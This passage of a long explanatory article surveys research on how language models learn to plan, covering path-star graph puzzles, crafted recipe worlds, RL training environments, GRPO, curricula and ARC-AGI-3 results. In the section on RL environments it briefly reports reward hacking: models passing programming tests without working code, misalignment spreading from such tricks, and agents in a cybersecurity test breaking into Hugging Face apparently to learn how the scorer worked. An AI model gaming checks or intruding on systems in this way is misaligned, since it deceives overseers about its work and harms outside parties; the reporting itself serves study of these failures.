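The world model's predictions were too inaccurate to be useful, even though the agent looked only one step ahead. Self-judged practice hurt performance the most. The agent's success rate in Pokémon Crystal, which it had not practised, fell from 36% to 4%. Ashok and colleagues suspect that the agent could not tell its successes from its failures. The written guides raised the success rate in Bomberman Pocket from 72% to 88% but made the agent worse at several other games.

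The two systems had very different starting points, which may explain why this looks like the opposite of SIMA 2's result. SIMA 2 had already learned to play from a large amount of human data, and the SIMA Team had adjusted its judge to agree with human preferences. The Gemma agent had neither advantage. Ashok and colleagues also used standard versions of existing methods, so better versions might do well. The comparison suggests that an agent needs a trustworthy source of feedback before it can learn much from its own practice.

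A second part of the benchmark tests planning more directly. Ashok and colleagues gave an agent based on Gemini 3.6 Flash two official Pokémon games and two made by fans, Pokémon Brown and Pokémon Prism. Leading models could describe almost perfectly how to progress through the official games, but could give less than 30% of the steps for the fan-made ones.

At the start of Pokémon Red, an official game, the agent set itself the goal of walking out of town to trigger a scene with Professor Oak, though nothing on the screen indicated that this would happen. It soon had its first Pokémon, won a battle and reached the next city. In Pokémon Brown, the same agent walked in and out of houses in the first town and did not try to leave town during its first 100 steps. It never obtained a Pokémon in either fan-made game.

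Much of what looked like long-term planning in Pokémon Red was therefore probably recall of text about the game. The agent did not have to predict where leaving town would lead, because that text already contained the answer. Its failure in Pokémon Brown does not prove that it cannot plan, since it also had trouble with memory. Even in Pokémon Red, it eventually got stuck because it kept trying to choose a first Pokémon when it already had one.

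## What training text must contain for a language model to plan

A Gemini agent could follow a route in Pokémon Red that people had already described in text, but it could not find a route in the fan-made Pokémon Brown. To test whether language models can learn more from text than known routes, researchers often train small models on text they generated themselves, so that they know exactly what the models have read. Nobody outside the developer knows this about a commercial model.

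Training a model to predict the next word can reward planning. Suppose a story about making coffee opens with someone moving the milk carton away from the cupboard. A model can predict that sentence well only if it anticipates that the person will need a cup. But the model predicts each later word from all the earlier ones. Once the carton has been moved and the cupboard is open, "took out a cup" is easy to predict without looking ahead. Most words in a plan may be this easy, and the few that need foresight have little effect on the model's total loss.

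### One hard choice and many easy ones

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, reduced this problem to a puzzle called a path-star graph. Several paths lead away from a central point, and the model has to write out the path that ends at a given goal. In this small case, the start is K and the goal is W:

```
       ┌──> R ──> B ──> M
  K ───┤
       └──> T ──> D ──> W
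```

The model receives the links in random order, followed by the start and the goal. The correct answer is K, T, D, W.

Developers normally train language models by *teacher forcing*, in which the model predicts each word of the answer from the correct earlier words, even if it would have written different ones. When it predicts D, it is already given K and T, so it only has to find the link that begins with T. The same shortcut works for every later point on the path. The model has to choose between links only when it predicts T, because two begin at K. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

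The puzzle is easy to solve backwards, since only D leads to W and only T leads to D. A model that traced the path back from the goal before writing anything would always choose correctly. But once the model has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing more from the later words and has to discover the whole backward procedure from the first choice alone. If the procedure has five steps and the network could do ten different things at each, there are 100,000 combinations. A combination with only four correct steps does no better than guessing. This is the obstacle behind Ngo's second question, since a solution exists but no series of small improvements leads to it.

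The researchers trained several networks on 200,000 graphs of one shape, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape with different labels. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large, an early pretrained model from OpenAI. Path lengths count the starting node.

| Graph | Standard training | Earlier answer words hidden | Answer written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 points | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
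| 2 paths of 20 points | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of 5 points | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths of 5 points | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 points | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

With standard training, the model did no better than picking a path at random. It had learned only the shortcut. When the researchers supplied a random first step, it nearly always followed that path to the end, right or wrong, except on the graphs with 20 paths.

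Hiding the earlier answer words removes the shortcut, because the model must then predict the whole path from the graph. Accuracy rose first for the points nearest the goal, which suggests the model worked backwards. This method is unreliable, as *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes. A smaller transformer trained from scratch learned only the simplest graph this way, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, learned none. Writing the answer backwards worked much more widely. On the simplest graph, this change alone took the same network from guessing to near-perfect accuracy.

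In this failure, the model never learned which way to go. That differs from a long task where small errors add up, because there the model usually picks the right step, and a program that checks each step and backtracks can correct its mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they consider it unclear whether ordinary text causes the same failure. They add that a model might solve the puzzle if it was trained on worked examples of path-finding, with the steps written before the answer.

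### Which graphs teach a network to search

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on 883 million generated puzzles. Each puzzle lists one-way links between points, names a start and a goal, and asks only for the next point on a route from the start to the goal. They measured difficulty by *lookahead*, the number of steps the transformer must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. They compared three ways of generating the training puzzles.

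| Training graphs | How the program builds them | Result on held-out graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Links drawn at random, so most need a lookahead of 1 or 2 | Low accuracy even at a lookahead of 5, which occurs in training |
| Star | Varying numbers of paths of varying length from one centre | Reasonable on balanced graphs, worse on random ones |
| Balanced | Every lookahead up to 20 equally common, and rules of thumb made useless | Nearly perfect on all three types |

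The random graphs included hard cases, but cases become exponentially rarer as the lookahead they require increases. A huge and varied text corpus could have the same weakness if very little of it requires looking far ahead.

The network trained on balanced graphs also chose the correct first step on star graphs almost every time. This seems to conflict with the path-star result, since GPT-2 Large failed there even when it had to predict only the first step. But Saparov and colleagues used over 4,000 times as many examples, and their network could read the list of links in both directions. Their training also mixed easy and hard puzzles, whereas each path-star model trained on graphs of a single size. Neither study tested whether this mixture mattered, but it may have worked as a curriculum, because a network that can look two steps ahead may need only a small change to look three steps ahead.

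Saparov and colleagues also examined how the trained networks solve the puzzles. For each point, the network stores a set of points reachable from it. If B is in A's set and D is in B's set, a later layer can add D to A's set. The sets can double in size at each layer, so six layers could in theory cover 64 points. The networks merge sets less efficiently than that. One trained on lookaheads up to 12 also solved puzzles with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but none longer. Still, the network computes where many moves lead before it chooses one, which is close to decision-time planning.

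Saparov and colleagues trained 14 networks for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Making the networks larger did not solve this. On graphs of up to 31 points, larger networks reached a local minimum sooner, but their size had no clear relation to how much training they needed to get out of it. Networks that wrote out their search step by step could learn the task with fewer layers, but they still struggled on larger graphs. These results count against the strong scale view, though only for small networks. The researchers accept that much larger models might learn to search, and suggest that a curriculum might help.

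Harder examples can also do harm. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer that decides whether two points in a graph are connected. The paper proves that a model with L layers can do this when the points in a graph are at most 3ᴸ links apart (9 links for two layers, 27 for three). The model learns the exact procedure if most training graphs are within this limit, but graphs beyond it push the model towards a rule of thumb based on how many links each point has. Standard transformers also learned the exact procedure when the researchers removed the oversized graphs from training.

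How well transformers learn also depends on the shape of the graphs. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers reached near-perfect accuracy on grids but generalised poorly on graphs made of separate chains. Useful training examples therefore have to be hard enough that shortcuts fail, but within what the network can compute. Teachers that select levels by learnability also aim for a middle range of difficulty, but their range moves as the student improves, whereas the limit Ye and colleagues found depends on the number of layers.

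### Crafting tasks of controlled length

Someone making coffee has to know already that beans need grinding, whereas the prompt for a graph puzzle lists every link. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested planning that relies on prior knowledge, using invented recipes that the model could learn only from its training text. They built three worlds, called Fantasy Alchemy, Livestock Farming and Electronic Assembly. Each has 4,000 items in 200 categories, and recipes turn one or two items into a new one. The model receives a target, an inventory that includes a few useless items, and the category of each item. It can take at most 20 actions.

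In one task, the model must make a Star Elixir, which requires a Ruby Matrix and a Unicorn Matrix, but it has neither. A Ruby Matrix requires a Nymph Gel and a Quartz Solution, and a Nymph Gel requires a Mithril Nugget and a Sylph Thread, both of which are in the inventory. The right first action is to combine the nugget and the thread. In the example Men and colleagues give, the model finished the elixir on its fifteenth action.

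The researchers trained models from scratch with about 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The test had 480 short tasks (one to five actions), 480 middle tasks (six to eight) and 480 long tasks (nine or more). The tasks used familiar recipes, but their combinations of items did not appear in the training text. The table shows how often a model succeeded in at least one of eight attempts.

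| Tasks in the training text | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short tasks | 93.12% | 0.83% | 0.00% |
| All short tasks, 5% of middle tasks | 93.75% | 51.88% | 1.25% |
| All short and middle tasks | 98.33% | Over 87% | 2.71% |
| All short and middle tasks, 5% of long tasks | 91.25% | 47.29% | 11.46% |
| All short and middle tasks, 50% of long tasks | 98.54% | 90.00% | 78.54% |

The model trained only on short tasks learned to carry out recipes and chain a few of them, but it almost never completed a longer chain. Adding about 2,000 longer examples, 5% of the available middle tasks, to roughly 300,000 short ones made a large difference.

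The effect of adding 5% of the long tasks, about 850 of them, is less clear. That model had also trained on all the middle tasks, so its 11.46% success on long tasks should be compared with 2.71%, not zero. Its success on middle tasks fell from over 87% to 47.29%, and nothing in the design obviously explains the drop. If results vary this much between training runs, the rise from 2.71% to 11.46% is weak evidence. The rise to 78.54% with half of the long tasks is much stronger evidence. Adding the other half did not help, and the gap between short and long tasks grew from 20 to 27 percentage points.

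These results fit the strong environment view, but a model trained only on tasks with five or fewer actions also had no training on long histories or long chains of reasoning. It may have failed because the text was longer than anything in its training, rather than because it couldn't combine recipes. Researchers could test this by adding irrelevant actions to the short training tasks until their histories were as long as those of the long tasks.

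*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a 2025 paper by Yuan and others that Men and colleagues cite, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about combining skills. Its subtitle states that language models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. The two claims are compatible because Men and colleagues trained their short-task model to imitate text and did not follow this with reinforcement learning. Imitation may fail to teach a model to combine recipes even if reinforcement learning would succeed.

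### Reasoning backwards before acting

Men and colleagues also trained two models on the same tasks with different text. One model generated only its next action. Before acting, the other generated the recipe for the target, the missing ingredients and the steps for making them. The researchers describe this as building a world model in text, because a recipe specifies what an action will produce.

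The written reasoning raised average success from 89.5% to 98.9% on short tasks. It added 39.3 percentage points on medium-length tasks and 45.8 on long ones. The model that wrote only actions learned its training tasks faster but levelled off sooner.

The path-star puzzle suggests two reasons why the reasoning helped. Before the model chooses an action, the text works backward from the target, which leaves few options at each step. The text also breaks one hard prediction into many easy ones, each with its own training signal.

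But the extra text also gave the model more computation, since it wrote about 223 tokens per action with reasoning and 30 without. No experiment tested a model that wrote a similar amount of irrelevant text, so the benefit of stating the recipes can't be separated from the benefit of more computation. Still, the gain on long tasks is large enough that it would be surprising if computation explained all of it.

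The reasoning in the training text came from a program that had access to the recipes and worked out each plan, so the model had a planner to imitate, like the chess network that learned from Leela's games. The model's success shows that a language model can learn a planning procedure from written examples and apply it to new combinations of items. The Sokoban agents had no such examples and had to discover a procedure through reward.

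### Examples of bad decisions

Real text also records poor decisions. Men and colleagues imitated this by writing some training examples in four bad styles, in which the model skips the reasoning and picks unsuitable items. They kept the amount of data and training the same.

With only good examples, the success rate averaged 79.3% across all task lengths. When half the examples were bad, the success rate was 68.1% on short tasks, 9.3% on medium ones and 0.9% on long ones. When two thirds were bad, the model almost never completed a medium or long task. Using four good styles of reasoning instead of one made little difference, so the variety of styles did not cause the drop.

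Men and colleagues attribute the collapse to accumulating errors. When they later examined attempts at middle tasks, very few of the successful ones contained a wrong step, so the models seldom recovered from a mistake. They recommend adding examples that start from an error and show how to correct it. But their experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from the wrong actions, because the bad examples also lacked reasoning. Text with sound reasoning and an occasional wrong action might do much less harm.

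### When reinforcement learning helped afterwards

The researchers then trained three of these models further with two methods. The first, GRPO, is a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model makes several attempts at the same task, receives a reward only for finishing it, and becomes more likely to repeat what the better attempts did. In the second, *on-policy distillation*, the model also makes its own attempts, but a teacher model that already solves the tasks provides a target for every word.

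The table gives average success over all lengths and all three worlds. Each cell with three figures shows the results of further training on short, middle and long tasks, in that order.

| Examples in the original text | Before | After GRPO | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All good | 79.3% | 79.4%, 79.0%, 79.2% | 77.6%, 77.9%, 78.2% |
| Half good | 26.1% | 36.2%, 39.6%, 38.5% | 42.7%, 41.4%, 41.3% |
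| One third good | 15.2% | 22.6%, 14.9%, 13.6% | 33.6%, 34.1%, 33.8% |

Men and colleagues divide the results into three regions. Reinforcement learning was *unnecessary* for the model trained only on good examples, because all its styles of reasoning worked about equally well and there was no better one to select. It was *effective* for the model trained on examples that were half good, which had learned both good and bad habits and succeeded often enough for the reward to reinforce the good ones.

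The third region is *unsupported*, where a better habit exists but the method cannot find it. GRPO fell into this region when only a third of the examples were good and the practice tasks were middle or long. If every attempt in a group fails, all of them get the same reward and the model learns nothing from comparing them. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight attempts contains no success about 92% of the time. Even a successful attempt gets only one reward for its whole sequence of actions. Short practice tasks still helped this model, so whether reinforcement learning worked depended on the choice of practice tasks.

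Distillation worked over a wider range because the teacher gives feedback on every word. But it needs a teacher that can already plan, and these teachers succeeded 100% of the time. Even with such a teacher, the model trained on the worst examples completed only about 5% of long tasks after distillation.

Some of the improvement carried over between worlds. The further training used only alchemy tasks, but GRPO on the middle ones also raised the half-good model's success on middle farming tasks from 9.7% to 31.3% and on middle electronics tasks from 5.3% to 20.6%. The model already knew those worlds' recipes from its original training, so GRPO probably strengthened its habit of reasoning before acting.

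Recipes were harder to change. When the teacher had learned different alchemy recipes, distillation lowered the student's success on middle alchemy tasks from 13.0% to 6.1%, while its success on middle farming tasks rose to 27.0%. Men and colleagues conclude that further training is good at selecting general habits but poor at adding specific knowledge. They think developers should supply that knowledge through imitation.

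These experiments provide little evidence about whether reinforcement learning can create an ability to plan, because all three models had been trained on examples of good long plans. Men and colleagues suspect that further training mainly made the models use those plans more often. This supports the view that pretraining supplies the ability and later training brings it out, but only for models whose pretraining text contained examples of it.

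### Learning from one teacher after another

Training on several worlds in sequence can also erase earlier skills. Men and colleagues trained a model with a teacher for alchemy, then one for farming, then one for electronics. They designed each world so that one style of reasoning led to a wrong action.

In one version of the experiment, the original training text also included a style that worked in all three worlds. The model came to use that style and kept its earlier skills, finishing with about 90% success on short tasks in each world. In the other version, the original text lacked the shared style, and training with the last teacher reduced the model's success on short alchemy tasks from 90.0% to 15.6%.

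In another experiment, distillation in an alchemy world made one style of reasoning more common there, but the model did not start using it in a farming world, where the original training text had never included it. Whether planning carries over to another environment may therefore depend on text the model was trained on long before distillation.

### From invented recipes to ordinary text

The graph and crafting studies both found that a model needs examples it can't solve by a shortcut, and that whether the examples require looking ahead matters more than how many there are. But these examples are much narrower than general planning. Men and colleagues tested only one size of model, so their results don't show whether a model a thousand times larger would combine short skills without seeing long tasks. Large models may also have learned to combine steps from text other than recipes, such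 as computer programs or mathematical proofs.

The crafting worlds also leave out much of what makes real tasks difficult. The model receives its whole inventory as correctly labelled text, and a correct recipe always works. It never has to find a hidden capsule or detect that a cup has slipped. The held-out tasks change the items but keep the recipes, so they test new combinations in familiar environments rather than adaptation to new rules.

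Ordinary text, by contrast, contains procedures of every length, often with explanations. But finished text seldom includes the options its writer rejected, and a coffee recipe rarely covers what to do when the cup doesn't fit. Developers can write or generate examples that include such reasoning, as Men and colleagues did. They can also let a large pretrained model practise and reward what works, and the model's own attempts might then provide the missing examples.

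## Reinforcement learning environments for language models

A pretrained model can learn from its own attempts only if its environment responds to its actions and indicates whether each attempt succeeded. Developers build most such environments out of software because a database or a code interpreter is easy to copy and reset, so the tasks are mostly programming, shopping and office work. Any benefit of this training for a robot has to come from general habits, such as checking a condition before acting on it.

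### One environment from start to finish

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-World*, built 1,978 environments from databases that an AI agent collected on the web. One of them simulates the customer service desk of an online shop. In an example task, a customer wants to return several recent purchases:

1. The model receives the request and descriptions of 17 tools, which are small programs that read or change the shop's records.
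2. The records are the hidden state. The model learns what they contain only from the results of its tool calls.
3. The model finds the customer by name and postcode, then looks up four orders to see which ones qualify for a return.
4. It asks the customer which items to send back and where the refund should go, then submits the return. This changes the order's status in the database.
5. A check tests four conditions. The items must come from a delivered order and match the customer's choice exactly, the refund must go where the customer asked, and the order must now have the status "return requested".
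6. The reward is 1 if the attempt meets every condition and 0 otherwise.

For tasks with written criteria, a second language model judges whether each criterion is met. For the other tasks, a script inspects the answer or the final state of the database.

The model has to check the orders before it submits anything, but it could follow a standard returns routine to do this. Dong and colleagues made their tasks harder by lengthening the chains of tool calls to more than 20 turns on average and removing hints about which tools to use. These changes make a memorised routine less useful, although a model may still succeed by reacting sensibly to each result.

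The model attempts each task eight times, and GRPO, the training method that Men and colleagues also used, compares the attempts. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give the score for attempt i, called its advantage, as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ)

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of the eight attempts succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the words and tool calls in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. This includes any sensible steps that a failed attempt contained.

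Training strengthens any behaviour that passes the check, even if it doesn't accomplish the task. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) describes a model that learned to make programming tests pass without writing working code. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) found that a model that had learned such tricks also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Models can also focus on graders outside training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, as OpenAI described in a technical report the following month. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. Environments that language models build automatically probably contain many checks that a model can pass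 without doing the task. In *Agent-World*, for example, a tool only has to pass more than half of its own tests to be included.

### When a group of attempts teaches nothing

The formula shows why a model learns nothing from a group of failures, as in the crafting experiments. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The same is true if all eight attempts succeed. For a task that the model solves with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both outcomes is

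1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is about 99% when p is 0.5, 34% when p is 0.05 or 0.95, and 8% when p is 0.01 or 0.99. Dong and colleagues trained on 32 tasks at a time. If the model solved each task 1% of the time, it would learn nothing from about 30 of them. The variance of a pass-or-fail reward is p(1 − p), which is also the learnability score that some teachers use to choose levels.

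Long tasks are especially likely to produce groups of failures, because errors compound. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on language-model agents and found that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Many developers therefore add feedback on individual steps.

*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit. Its reward combines two scores, one for matching the tool calls in a reference solution and one for leaving the database in the right state, and subtracts a penalty for long sequences. Eight imperfect attempts can therefore receive different rewards. Weighting the two scores equally worked best, and using either alone lowered accuracy. But rewarding a match with the reference solution can penalise a different plan that would have worked.

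Another option is to discard the uninformative groups and draw more tasks, as a variant of GRPO called DAPO does. The discarded attempts still use compute, so it is more efficient to choose suitable tasks in the first place and update the choice as the model improves.

### Easy first, or medium first

*RLVE* (2025) trains language models in 400 environments that generate problems and check the answers automatically. When the model does well on the current range of difficulty, the range moves towards harder problems. A fixed collection of problems will eventually contain little that the model can learn from.

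In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that ordering problems from easy to hard was not clearly the best approach. They used the same language model, GPT-OSS 120B, as both teacher and student. The teacher reasoned at length and wrote programming problems, and the student attempted each one 32 times with only brief reasoning. The teacher then wrote a harder version if the student's success rate was above 65%, or an easier one if it was zero. This produced about four times as many usable problems as writing each one independently.

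The researchers sorted problems by difficulty and trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in several ways.

| Training problems | Result |
|---|---|
| Easy only | Fast early progress, but weaker on harder tests |
| Medium only | Slightly slower, but as good or better overall |
| Hard only | Much slower, with weaker results on programming tests |
| All levels mixed evenly | Easy problems dominated the training |
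| Easy, then medium, then hard | Fast progress, but weaker on harder tests |
| Medium, then easier | More balanced, with better results on medium tests |
| Hard, then easier | Slower, and results varied widely between runs |

Sancaktar and colleagues suggest that starting with easy problems wastes the model's early exploration. Reinforcement learning gradually narrows the range of answers a model tries, so a model that spends early training on problems it can already solve may try too few approaches when it reaches hard ones. On hard problems, however, the model explores but rarely gets a reward.

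When training moved from medium to easier problems, scores on medium and hard tests stopped improving and sometimes fell slightly. The researchers say they don't yet know whether this order is better than training on medium problems throughout. The difficulty ratings came from GPT-OSS 120B, a much larger model than Qwen3-8B, so problems rated "medium" may not have been ones that Qwen3-8B solved about half the time.

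The researchers also tested whether easy problems help more when they lead directly to a particular hard one. In one chain, the hard problem is to find the smallest angle that covers all the roads leaving each point on a map. The medium problem does this for a single list of compass bearings, and the easy one asks for the angle between two bearings. The researchers built 1,012 such chains and compared them with unrelated problems of similar difficulty. With the two easy-to-hard schedules, the chains helped the model solve more of the medium and hard training problems, but made only a marginal difference on other tests. This supports stepping stones less strongly than Ngo's argument might suggest, although programming problems may already share enough skills for unrelated ones to work as stepping stones.

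### Models that design their own practice

Some systems use a language model to decide what an agent should practise next. *EnvGen* (2024) used one to write training environments for a small agent learning Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. The agent, with fewer than 5 million parameters, did better than one that consulted GPT-4 several times at every step to choose its moves. It also beat agents that simply trained longer in the original game or followed an easy-to-hard curriculum.

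Dong and colleagues used a similar loop for language models. After a round of training, a diagnostic agent reads records of the model's failures, identifies the environments where the model did worst, and writes guidelines for new tasks. Two rounds raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on database tasks from 29.5% to 38.1%, with most of the gain in the first round. But each round also added training, so without a comparison model trained on as many untargeted tasks, it is unclear how much the diagnosis contributed.

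In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), the model being trained also designs its next training environment. After each stage of training, it receives a summary of its behaviour, its failures on validation tasks and the current settings, then proposes new settings, so a person does not have to redesign the environment between stages. The test environment, MAPF-FrozenLake, is adjustable, so researchers can study which information leads to useful changes and whether training also improves the model's diagnosis of its own weaknesses. But a model that misunderstands why it failed may design training that preserves the misunderstanding, so the tests of its progress need to be independent of its proposals.

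### More environments and more varied ones

Dong and colleagues also trained models with 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments. They tested each model on querying a database, searching the web, using tools over several turns, and airline customer service. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The largest gains came between 10 and 500 environments. Adding more still helped, but less.

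About half of the total rise came from web search, where the score went from 7.0% to 47.0%. The overall starting score also matches the average for the original Qwen3-8B, so the total rise includes the effect of learning to use tools at all. The main *Agent-World* models began by imitating 40,000 examples from a larger model, which may have contributed much of the gain. The rise between 10 and 500 environments is better evidence that adding environments helps, but it is unclear from the description of the experiment whether the number of tasks also grew. If it did, the models may have benefited from more practice as well as more varied practice.

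Xu and colleagues trained models on 50, 75 and 85 environments, and scores for multi-turn tool use rose with each increase. The gain from 75 to 85 was smaller than the gain from 50 to 75, which they interpret as diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so one would expect a smaller gain even without diminishing returns.

They also compared their models with ones trained on two larger collections, EnvScaler and Agent World Model (AWM). The table shows the results for versions of Qwen3-8B, averaged over four benchmarks of tool use and conversation.

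| Training | Environments | Training tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0 | 0 | 29.2 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 28.7 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 32.7 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 33.4 |

The model trained in the most environments did slightly worse than the original model. EnvFactory had the best average with the fewest environments, although EnvScaler led on multi-turn tool use, by 51.9 to 49.0. The table shows that the number of environments doesn't reliably predict the result when their quality and the training method also vary. We can't conclude from it that fewer environments are better, because the three teams used different training methods and tasks.

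*RLVE* offers more direct evidence that training on more environments improves performance in new ones. The model consistently improved on environments it had not trained on as the number of training environments grew. After training on all 400 environments, its overall performance on six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic also improved.

The experiment by Sancaktar and colleagues separates variety from quantity most clearly. They compared 20,000 problems from one environment with 5,000 from each of four. All four involve short programs, but ask for different things:

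- write a program that fits some example inputs and outputs
- find an input that produces a given output
- predict the output for a given input
- find an input that makes a program fail a test

The model trained on all four did better on mathematics, which neither model had practised. On programming tests, it did slightly worse with one attempt but better when it needed only one success in ten. Both models trained on the same number of problems, so more data can't explain the difference. But adding real programming problems brought little benefit, as a model trained on 81,000 levelled off about as early as one trained on 25,000.

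Some of these tasks resemble parts of planning. Predicting a program's output requires working out what an action will do, and finding an input that produces a given output requires reasoning back from a goal. The improvement in mathematics fits the idea that practising such skills separately helps in other subjects. But the researchers changed all the tasks together, so any of them might have caused the improvement.

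### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

None of these experiments shows whether practice gave the models new abilities or only made existing ones more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined this using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their original versions when k was small, but the original versions solved more problems when k was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models better at finding answers they could already produce, but had reduced the range of problems they could solve.

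Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises this to 90% for one and lowers it to zero for the other. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the original model will almost certainly solve both problems, but the trained model will solve only one.

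One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts may guess the answer to a mathematics problem without reasoning correctly. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that trained models kept an advantage on some competition problems even with many attempts. The objection is weaker for programming, where a lucky guess is much less likely to pass a good set of tests.

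Another reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. On some tasks, the trained model often succeeded where the original had failed no matter how many attempts it made.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan and others, 2025) tests whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. The researchers first taught a model a set of invented functions that change strings of text. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions then enabled the model to handle longer combinations, but training it to imitate correct answers to the same problems did not. The ability to combine functions also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine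 skills it already has, at least in a simple setting where researchers know what the model has learned.

More recent results suggest that each side is right in some cases. Men and colleagues found in 2026 that reinforcement learning helped when a model's earlier training had included good plans and the model succeeded often enough to earn rewards. The ten-attempt results from Sancaktar and colleagues suggest that varied environments can reduce the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed. But Sancaktar and colleagues compared two trained models, not a trained model with the original it came from, and ten attempts are far fewer than the hundreds at which the original models did better than the trained ones.

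The distinction between new and old abilities is also less clear for long tasks. If a model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, independently of the others, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If practice raises the success rate per step to 95%, it completes the task 36% of the time. The original model could do each step, but it would almost certainly have failed the whole task in a test of a few hundred attempts. Practice can therefore help a model complete long plans that it almost never completed before, even if it teaches no new kind of step.

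### Learning when to plan

A model that plans also has to decide how often to do it. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, define the benefit of a new plan as

A = E[V(new plan) − V(old plan)]

where V is the total future reward that the agent expects if it follows the plan. The agent should replan only if this benefit exceeds the cost of writing the plan, the time it takes, and the confusion that can result from changing course too often. Plans also go out of date at different rates. A detailed list of movements gives clear guidance but becomes useless sooner than a general strategy.

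One study tested a 70-billion-parameter language model on Crafter and on a maze-like graph where it could see only the nearby points. Without further training, the model did best when it planned every few steps, and worse when it planned before every action or never planned. In the graph, the study linked excessive planning to unnecessary backtracking.

They then trained a smaller model in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate 1,024 Crafter games played by the larger model, which had written plans at varying intervals. It imitated the games better when the training data included these plans than when it contained only the actions. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded progress in the game and penalized longer plans. The model learned to make a plan, follow it and replan when necessary, and it learned faster than a model trained to act without written plans.

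After reinforcement learning, the model could also follow plans written by people, and did so better than after imitation alone. With human guidance, it collected a diamond, the final achievement in Crafter, which it could not do alone. The written plan therefore affected what the agent did, and the result suggests that the agent's own plans limited it more than its ability to carry them out.

The experiment doesn't show that reward alone can teach planning, since the model first copied plans from a larger one. Writing a plan also gives the model extra computation, which might explain part of its advantage. The game waits while the model plans, so planning time carried effectively no penalty in the researchers' framework. A robot carrying a full cup would have to learn a different trade-off between planning and acting, because the world keeps moving while it plans.

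### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well a model handles interactive environments it has not seen. The model plays small games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. According to the foundation's revised paper, the highest score by a leading model was 0.50% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra did far better in September.

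*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two scores for Astra from the same day: 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A *harness* is the software that passes a model observations, carries out its actions and manages its record of what has happened. The Standard harness treats models from every company alike, so the foundation uses that score for comparisons. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, which is the material the model can refer to while choosing its next move.

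The scores are strong evidence against the claim that language models can act only in environments they already know. They are weaker evidence that models plan, because a model can also succeed by exploring systematically and keeping good records. The 37-point difference between the harnesses suggests that record-keeping matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues describe it as an open problem how much of an agent's ability on long tasks comes from the model and how much from its harness.

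The test also leaves out most of what makes physical action difficult. In these games, each move takes effect exactly as the rules specify, and nothing changes until the next move. A robot has to cope with slipping objects and incomplete views while the world keeps changing, so even a perfect score would not show that Astra could operate an unfamiliar coffee machine. The scores also can't show whether Astra's performance came from its training environments or its pretraining.

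### From text to simulated bodies

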